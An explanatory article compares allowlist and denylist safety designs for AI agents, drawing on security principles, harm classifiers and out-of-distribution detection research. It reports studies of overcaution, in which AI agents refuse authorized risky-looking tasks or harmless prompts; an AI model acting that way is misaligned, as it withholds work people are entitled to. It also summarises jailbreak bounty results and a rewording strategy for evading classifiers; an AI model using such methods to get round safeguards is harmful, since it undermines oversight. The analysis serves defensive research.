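# Permitting only recognized actions or blocking harmful ones: two safety designs for AI

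## What are the two designs, and how do they differ?

AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf by issuing refunds, sending email, editing files and running commands. A developer who wants to keep such a system from doing harm has two basic options, an allowlist or a denylist. An allowlist sets out what the system may do. If the system doesn't recognize a case as permitted, it does nothing or hands the case to a person. A denylist sets out what the system may not do, and the system goes ahead with everything else.

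A shop's customer-service assistant illustrates the difference. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote a policy for such an assistant as part of τ-bench, a test of how well language models follow a company's rules while using its software. Among other actions, the assistant may process returns of delivered orders, but it may send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, includes a newer version of the policy. Under that version, the assistant denies requests that break the rules and transfers customers to a human when their requests are outside its range of actions.

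Suppose such an assistant receives three requests. One customer wants to return a kettle and get a refund to the card they paid with. Another wants a refund sent to a stranger's card. A third asks the assistant to change the reason on a return that closed last month from "changed my mind" to "arrived broken". The people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate edits to closed returns. This last request could be an honest correction or a first step toward a false damage claim.

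| Request | With an allowlist | With a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the kettle to the original card (plainly permitted) | Acts | Acts |
| Send a refund to a stranger's card (plainly prohibited) | Does not act | Does not act |
| Change the reason on a closed return (unforeseen) | Does not act | Acts |

The two designs differ only on the closed return, and this follows from how they are defined. P is the set of permitted cases, D is the set of prohibited cases, and U is everything on neither list. The allowlist system acts on P, while the denylist system acts on everything outside D, which is P and U together. As long as both lists are accurate and no case is on both, the designs differ only on U.

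Some security products offer this choice as a setting. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) is the US standards agency NIST's guidance on software that controls which programs may run on a computer ("whitelist" and "blacklist" are older words for allowlist and denylist). It describes three forms of enforcement, which differ only in how they treat a program on neither list. The software can block the program, run it, or ask the user. Coding agents that ask permission before running a command work like the third form.

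### The security argument for allowlists

The case for starting from permission is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that hold many users' data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," an idea they trace to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The system denies access by default, and the designer specifies the conditions for granting it.

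Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, and denying access to those is safer. Second, an error in code that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should have access, so people find it quickly. An error in code that excludes people tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which can go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which people outside cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

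Both kinds of mistake occur in current AI agents. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate written company policies into software rules that check each action an agent proposes. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. No conversation could get past that point, so a single trial run would expose the error. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found a permissive error in Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Its optional safety check uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, the code allows the action. Five of the six paths through the check allow the action, and a user would have little reason to suspect that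 the check had failed.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings and did not offer them as absolute rules. They called a mistaken refusal "a safe situation", but their list of security violations includes denial of use, in which an intruder keeps legitimate users from their data.

Thirty years later Marcus Ranum, who had written firewall software in the 1990s, argued that a list of what to allow is easier to maintain than a list of what to block because it is much shorter. His 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* puts "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness" second. Early network managers had switched off a handful of risky services and let all other traffic in, so whenever a new hole appeared in another service, they had to block it before attackers used it. Antivirus software had the same problem on a larger scale. A typical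 package covered more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts counted 200 to 700 new threats a month, while Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. Allowing only those 30 programs would also stop viruses that nobody had written yet.

Ranum had tried this on an online banking project, where the client wanted to divert known attacks away from its website. He persuaded the client to instead divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and reported that the site held up well. Executives often told him their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program in use. He replied that a chief technology officer ought to have at least a rough idea. That may be fair for programs, but the argument depends on a permitted list short enough for someone to write down.

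Keeping the list current also takes work. The most precise entry that Sedgewick and colleagues discuss is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A patched program has a new fingerprint, so the control software may treat it as unknown and block it until someone updates the list. Looser entries need less upkeep but let more through. If the list identifies programs by filename alone, an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlisting for machines at high risk, call for a risk assessment before its use on ordinary managed office computers, and consider it generally infeasible on home and small-office machines that nobody manages centrally. They also advise testing it in a monitoring mode, which logs what runs and blocks nothing.

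### Exact lists and learned recognizers

When software checks an item against an exact list, such as a list of hashes, the item either matches an entry or doesn't. The 1975 paper's glossary describes authorization with the same certainty. It defines a capability, one of the standard means of granting access, as an unforgeable ticket that counts as "incontestable proof" of authorization. People can still put the wrong items on an exact list, or identify them by something as weak as a filename.

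*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on the requests going into its customer-facing assistants and on the answers coming out. The paper divides all possible queries into a set to allow and a set to block. Neither set can be listed in full, because people can phrase a request in an effectively unlimited number of ways. Instead, categories of request are described in words, and a language model compares each incoming message with the descriptions and answers "allow" or "block". A model used this way is a recognizer if it judges whether a case belongs to the permitted set, and a harm detector if it judges whether a case is prohibited. Uber's filter can do either job or both, depending on which descriptions its operators supply.

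A recognizer only estimates membership, and this affects the 1975 argument directly. A request that nobody thought of cannot match an entry on a precise exact list, so the system refuses it. A recognizer assesses that request like any other, and may accept it if it looks enough like something permitted. The customer with the closed return might write "I need to fix something on my return", and a recognizer that has learned what return requests look like could let it through. In that case the bottom row of the table no longer holds by construction. It depends on how the recognizer treats unknown inputs, meaning cases of a kind absent from both its training and the list. (Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that tries to build classifiers able to reject them.)

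Saltzer and Schroeder, Ranum and the NIST guide all argued for lists that software can check. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a position paper, urges developers to apply the 1975 principles to agents built on language models. How much of the original reasoning still applies in that setting depends on whether a particular safeguard relies on an exact check or an estimate.

Most agents contain some of both designs. A developer can state the rule against refunds to a stranger's card in the model's instructions and hope that the model complies, write code that compares the card with the one on the order, or give the assistant no tool that accepts a card number. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, and sorted the 5,017 constraints there by how firmly the program enforces them. Programs checked 70.5% of the constraints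 in code and secured another 7.6% by withholding the capability. The remaining 22% or so existed only as instructions to the model.

The rules that Yu and colleagues compiled belong with the code checks. Their software decides on each proposed action in microseconds without consulting a model, using only facts from tool results and the user's messages. On a retail assistant in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it cut the share of data-changing actions that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. Violations can remain because an exact check enforces only the encoded rules, which may not capture the whole policy.

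Even when a model makes the judgment, ordinary code sets the default. STORM, a research-and-writing system in Weng and colleagues' sample, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a user's topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, has a check with the reverse default and makes a tool call only if the reply contains "yes".

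### Measuring the errors

When a system can only estimate whether an action belongs on its list, comparing the two designs requires error rates. In an invented example, the refund assistant receives 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 harmful. It acts on 860, of which 855 are harmless and 5 are harmful. The first five rows below use this example, and the last two use separate small invented samples.

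| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The confidence score above which the system acts | With a threshold of 0.80, the system acts on a request that scores 0.83 and not on one that scores 0.79 |
| False permit | A harmful action that the system lets through | 5 of the 100 harmful requests, a rate of 5% |
| False refusal | A harmless action that the system blocks or declines | 45 of the 900 harmless requests, also 5% |
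| Coverage | The share of cases in which the system acts | 860 of 1,000, or 86% |
| Fallback | What happens when the system does not act: stopping, refusing, or asking a person | Of the other 140 requests, 40 meet a refusal and 100 go to staff, who need five hours at three minutes each |
| FPR@95 | The share of unknown inputs that the system accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of known ones | The threshold that admits 190 of 200 known requests also admits 60 of 200 unknown ones: 30% |
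| AUROC | The chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Known requests score 0.9 and 0.7, unknown ones 0.8 and 0.4; the known request wins 3 of the 4 pairings: 0.75 |

Raising the threshold makes the system act less often, so false permits fall or stay level and false refusals rise or stay level. The choice of model can force a similar trade-off. Pal and colleagues tried a small model that let through 11% of a set of generic attacks but approved only 49% to 67% of ordinary requests, depending on the sample. The larger model that Uber deployed let through 15% of the attacks and approved 99% to 100% of the ordinary requests. On the team's broader benchmark, with carefully revised descriptions of what each assistant may do, the false-permit rate was 4.7% and the false-refusal rate was about 3.6%.

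FPR@95 and AUROC come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different source than the training data. FPR stands for false-positive rate, and papers differ on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted, as in the table. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats anomalies as positive and uses a threshold that catches 95% of them, so its FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, which is a false-alarm rate rather than a miss rate.

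AUROC does not have this problem. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) defines it as the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, which is the table's definition with the scale reversed. AUROC's weakness is that it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a working system usually runs at one. For eight of nine kinds of anomaly in OOD-RL-Bench, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-positive rate.

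Neither number measures harm. An unknown input that the system accepts is a false permit only if the action is harmful, and the customer with the closed return may have ticked the wrong box by mistake. A familiar kind of request, such as a refund for a kettle that the customer broke on purpose, can be harmful and still get a high score.

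## What do systems that detect harmful cases miss?

A company that wants to keep a chatbot from helping people build weapons can describe the forbidden subjects and train a harm detector to estimate whether a conversation falls under one of them, because it cannot list every sentence the chatbot should refuse. This design is still a denylist, but it relies on an estimate instead of an exact match.

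A well-documented example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detectors had to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

### Building a harm detector

Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution. The version for chemical weapons lists prohibited topics, such as producing or acquiring restricted chemicals, and a larger number of permitted ones, such as school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household products. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and insider trading, because Anthropic relies on the model's own safety training, not this detector, to handle them.

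Sharma and colleagues next had a language model without safety training write questions across the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They expanded this set by translating and rewording the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they added ordinary harmless material. They then trained two classifiers on all of this data. One scores the user's message before the main model answers. The other scores the answer as the main model produces it, estimating after each word or word fragment whether the finished answer would be harmful.

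The last step is to set the thresholds. A high score means probable harm, so the system blocks above the threshold and acts below it, while a recognizer does the opposite. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on conversations with several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In use, the system doesn't answer a message that scores too high, and it stops an answer partway through if the answer's score gets too high.

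The permitted categories helped the classifiers catch harm as well as avoid false refusals. Adding examples from the permitted list to the training data improved detection by more than 40% over using only the general harmless pool. This is likely because the classifiers had to stay within a limit on false refusals. A classifier that confuses a chemistry lesson with a weapons question can do so only by using a higher threshold for blocking, which makes it miss more harmful cases.

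The permitted list doesn't change the default, though. A conversation that resembles neither list gets whatever score the training produces, and a low score lets it through. The one exception in the input classifier's instructions is that it should flag any conversation so garbled that its meaning is unclear.

### What the attack tests found

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so it was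 impractical to deploy.

A second version used smaller classifiers, a much longer permitted list and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts, including techniques absent from its training, from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. The paid attackers had worked on the prototype, so these figures don't show how well the second version would resist determined people.

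Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing found gaps when questions and answers were scored separately, because each could look harmless without the other. They replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the answer together with the question. This caught more harmful exchanges but took 50% more computation, so they first screened exchanges with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. In the final system, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go on to a full classifier.

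| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious gaps found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

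Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious gap, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't account for most of that drop.

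The low rate of gaps per attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can share it. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These systems cover a narrow subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open version of the method that covers many kinds of harm. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Across seven public tests, the smaller of the two models missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The company attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests.

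### One effect can take many forms

Some harmful cases are missed because people usually want to prohibit an effect, but a list has to describe the actions that cause it. The refund assistant's owners want to stop money from reaching someone who didn't pay. A rule against refunds to a stranger's card blocks one route, but moving store credit to another account or sending a replacement parcel to a new address has much the same effect. Each feature the shop adds may open another route, and the owners can't tell from the existing list that an entry is missing. They could prohibit store credit and address changes altogether, but most customers use them honestly.

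A general-purpose computer offers far more ways to reach the same goal than a shop does. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 real lists of commands that coding agents must not run, and found gaps in 69.0% to 98.6% of them. An allowlist blocks any command its writers forgot to include, which is the appeal of fail-safe defaults.

Unlike a fixed list, a learned detector can generalize to forms that nobody wrote down. The second version of Anthropic's classifiers blocked most jailbreaks built with techniques absent from the training data, and adding more kinds of rewording to that data generally helped. But the classifier still works from the form of the text, so it can still miss harmful requests. In the prototype's bounty program, one of the two main strategies in the most serious reports was to reword a harmful question as an innocent-sounding one. Sharma and colleagues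 attribute much of that strategy's success to their grading method, which could give credit for general knowledge as well as for usable instructions. Detectors also have difficulty telling the two apart.

### The wording may not settle the matter

Some requests are harmful only because of facts outside the message. "Send the refund to the card ending in 4417" is routine if the customer paid with that card, but may be theft if they didn't. Training on the wording can't separate the two cases, so the system has to check the order.

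Even within a single message, the topic is a poor guide to how a model will respond. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven small open models that could use a tool to fetch a web page. Each request gave the address of a page and asked the model to do something harmful with its contents. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed how often the models used the tool by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the harmful topic.

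Nawal and colleagues also trained classifiers to flag harmful requests before the tool ran. One type used the model's internal activations, and another used only the text of the request. Both seemed to work very well at first, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But the harmless requests in this comparison had lost both their harmful purpose and their sensitive topic, so a classifier could score well just by detecting the topic.

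For a harder test, the researchers had a language model write 296 harmless requests on the same topics, with aims such as education, fact-checking or protection. With its threshold unchanged, the activation-based classifier flagged 91% to 100% of them. When the researchers reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 19.3% to 85.6% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. After they retrained both types of classifier with the new harmless requests included, the classifiers caught 98.4% to 100% of the harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate.

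Nawal and colleagues say that even this result doesn't show that the classifiers are ready for deployment. A language model wrote the harmless requests, and real users may phrase theirs differently. All the requests followed controlled templates, so they had regularities that ordinary traffic lacks and that a classifier could rely on. The researchers also trained each classifier for one model, so the results don't show that it would work on another. The first-round classifiers also looked excellent until someone built a harder comparison, which is a reason to take these reservations seriously.

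With a 5% false-alarm rate, the retrained classifier would also block many harmless requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, it would catch about 99 of them and stop about 5,000 harmless ones.

### False refusals

Models seldom refuse everyday prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%, and some of those refusals may have been justified, since the sample probably contains a few harmful prompts. These models decide what to refuse without a separate detector. Older tests built from harmless prompts that sound dangerous have also become easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models through several of them and found that the classic ones leave little room for improvement.

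False refusals become more common as harmless requests get closer to a prohibited subject. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

Agents that act through tools do much worse. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, wrote four versions of each task, using the same tools and workflow. One is plainly harmless and one openly harmful. Another looks risky but is authorized, and the last looks routine but requires a forbidden action. The facts that settle the question, such as what authorization applies to a file, may appear only after the agent has started work. A selection of the results shows how the two difficult versions pull apart:

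| Model | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" variant | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can also fail a task through an ordinary mistake, so the first column doesn't measure only refusals. The two Qwen rows suggest that caution explains most of the shortfall, at least for that model. The uncensored variant completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks, so those were within the model's abilities, but it let through about a third of the forbidden actions.

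Kimi K3 blocked as many forbidden actions as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorized tasks, so GPT-5.5's extra failures did not make it safer on this test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones, across 21 open models, most of them older. On one test, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%.

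*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the biological target was. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also measured how well each model told the targets apart, using Youden's J, the share of dangerous cases refused minus the share of harmless cases refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting any more of the dangerous cases.

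Adjusting the threshold on a single detector reduces one kind of error but increases the other. These comparisons between models show that a better detector can reduce both, and that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety.

### The case for detection

Ranum favored allowlists because a computer runs far fewer legitimate programs than there are viruses. The proportions are reversed for a general assistant, because people may ask it about almost anything, while the prohibited topics in Anthropic's chemical-weapons rules fit in a few short lists. An allowlist would have to cover cooking, tax law, poetry and everything else people ask about, and it would refuse any topic its designers forgot. Anthropic's 2026 system flagged about one exchange in 2,000 and would have allowed the rest.

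A detector can also improve each time someone finds a failure. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found topics that a classifier refused too often, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false refusals. The gaps in that system then led to the 2026 design.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process for agents without retraining the underlying model. It stores safety rules in groups of similar cases and compares each new harmful case with those groups. A case unlike any of them starts a new group. A case that fits a group but adds something new gets its own rule there, and a close match refines the nearest existing rule. The system also retrieves the three most similar harmless cases and uses them to write an exemption, so that a new prohibition doesn't block similar legitimate work. With GPT-4o as the agent,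 it refused more than 93% of harmful requests and scored 63.6% on harmless tasks.

To help agents account for context, Yang and colleagues trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. On average across ten systems, completion of authorized tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of unauthorized actions that looked routine rose by 5.4 points.

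All of these methods depend on someone noticing the failure. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful permissions. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about wrongful refusals, and will have more reasons to loosen the detector than to tighten it. Anthropic paid $95,000 through its bounty program to find harmful requests that got through.

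## Does low confidence reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

The alternative to a harm detector is a recognizer, and the simplest one is an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold. Suppose the shop trains a classifier to sort messages into three kinds of permitted request: returns, order cancellations and exchanges. The classifier gives every message a probability for each kind. If the highest probability reaches the threshold, the assistant goes ahead. Otherwise, it hands the message to staff.

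Researchers call this approach "classification with a reject option", and the idea dates from the 1960s. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for acting on an input x as κ(x) ≥ τ, where κ(x) is the confidence score and τ the threshold. One reason it gives for wanting the option is that a model may receive inputs far from its training data. But such inputs often don't get low scores, so the rule doesn't reliably catch them.

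### How a classifier's scores become probabilities

For each class, the classifier first computes a number called a logit, which is higher when the input fits the class better. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities. With three logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first class is

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

and the other two follow the same pattern. Here are invented logits for two messages, the first an ordinary return and the second the request to edit a closed return:

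| Message | Quantity | Return | Cancel | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to send my kettle back" | Logit | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| | e^logit | 148.41 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| | Probability | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| "Change the reason on my closed return" | Logit | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| | e^logit | 7.39 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| | Probability | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The second message belongs to none of the three classes, and each of its logits is three lower than the kettle message's. Softmax gives both messages the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between logits. It also divides by the total, so the three probabilities sum to one and leave no probability for "none of these". With a threshold of 0.95, the assistant would act on both messages.

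An unfamiliar message would get a low score if its three logits were about equal, since each class would then have a probability near one third. But even a modest gap between the logits prevents this, because exponentials grow so fast. A class whose logit is four points higher than another's is about 55 times as probable.

### Confident answers far from the training data

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images, kept the ones a network classified most confidently, altered those at random and repeated the process. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

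A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Altering individual pixels for 20,000 rounds produced confidence of 99% or more in only 45 classes. Generating regular patterns was more effective, with a median confidence of 88% across the classes after 5,000 rounds. The patterns often included part of the object that the class named, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

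Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks learn the boundaries between classes rather than what the members of a class look like as a whole. The region that a network classifies as "baseball" can be far larger than the region that real baseballs occupy. The network gives high confidence to an image deep inside the larger region, even if the image is far from any real example.

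Fooling images come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how ordinary unfamiliar inputs score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested such inputs using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. This is now usually called maximum softmax probability, or MSP. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, but real digits tended to score higher, giving an AUROC of 0.90. Across their image tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Ranking inputs by confidence can therefore help identify unfamiliar ones, even though a confidence of 91% isn't reliable on its own.

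The ranking was worse when the unfamiliar inputs were similar to the familiar ones. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting posts on five others. A system trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech scored only 0.61 for detecting weblog text, and its average confidence on that text was 93%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks, high confidence is unavoidable far from the training data. A ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.

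The theorem assumes that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. Then for almost any input x, the network's confidence in its classification of α times x approaches 100% as the number α increases.

In the proof, the input moves outward along a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. With only one other class, a lead of 5 points gives 99.3% confidence. If the lead grows by half a point per unit of α, it reaches 15 points 20 units later, and the other class's probability is below one in a million.

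Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only moves this high confidence farther from the data. A reject option doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence passes any threshold. The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class also prevents arbitrarily high confidence on such inputs.

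The theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until four normally trained networks classified it with 99.9% confidence, then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. The networks still classified at least 98.7% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

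They also tried training networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, this cut the share of noise images accepted from 82% to zero, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photos. The networks still accepted 71.1% of photos from CIFAR-100, a similar set showing other objects, down from 71.5%. The closed return is more like a CIFAR-100 photo than like noise, because it shares most of its vocabulary with permitted requests.

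### Which label fits, and whether any label fits

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring can't fully repair these methods. A classifier's confidence reflects label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class is correct, whereas a recognizer must determine whether any of them is correct.

Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. A customer who writes "send it back or swap it, whichever is quicker" is making a familiar request, but a good classifier should divide its probability between "return" and "exchange". The request about the closed return is unfamiliar, yet "return" is the obvious choice if the classifier must pick one of its three labels.

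Li and colleagues found both situations in image models. The models were unsure how to label ImageNet photos that showed objects from several classes, even though the photos came from the same source as the training data. Confidence barely separated these ambiguous photos from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the opposite case, the models were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar photos.

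Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of unfamiliar images to see how common such errors are: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Three other confidence scores also accepted more than 60% on average. One of them was the largest raw logit, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards, so losing that level, as in the kettle example, can't fully explain the errors.

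A score with no information would accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the same share as familiar ones. The four scores did about that badly with BART, a language model in the same study that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96% accurate on familiar material, but the scores accepted 95% to 96% of unfamiliar sentence pairs drawn from image captions. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's detailed results give 83% to 88%, although its main text puts the figure above 92%.

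Another approach uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits, instead of the probabilities. If an input's features are far from those of every known class, the system declines to act. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training examples vary in each direction.

This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photos of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped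 almost completely.

Even when useful features exist, they are hard to identify. Using only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations. The combinations that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on textures and iNaturalist.

A shop could have the same problem with its three-class classifier. The difference between opening a return and editing a closed one doesn't help separate returns from cancellations, so training may never produce a feature for it, even with a million more examples of the three permitted requests.

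### Ensembles, density models and scale

One common proposal is to train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Bayesian methods do something similar by averaging over many plausible settings of one network's weights. Both are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the right classifier due to limited data.

Li and colleagues point out that this doubt shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited examples of the known classes, it would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested a Bayesian final layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. Fooling images can also defeat ensembles. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of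 three networks with different designs, their search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Another option is to estimate how probable an input is under the training data and reject improbable ones. But an improbable input can still be familiar. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that tracked the frequency of each breed would typically rate a dog as 100 times more anomalous than a cat, though both are familiar. A large image generator trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar, and it could accurately reconstruct many of them despite never having trained on them.

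Larger models with broader training do better. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability accepted 83% of unfamiliar images when used with ResNet-18, a small network. It accepted 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

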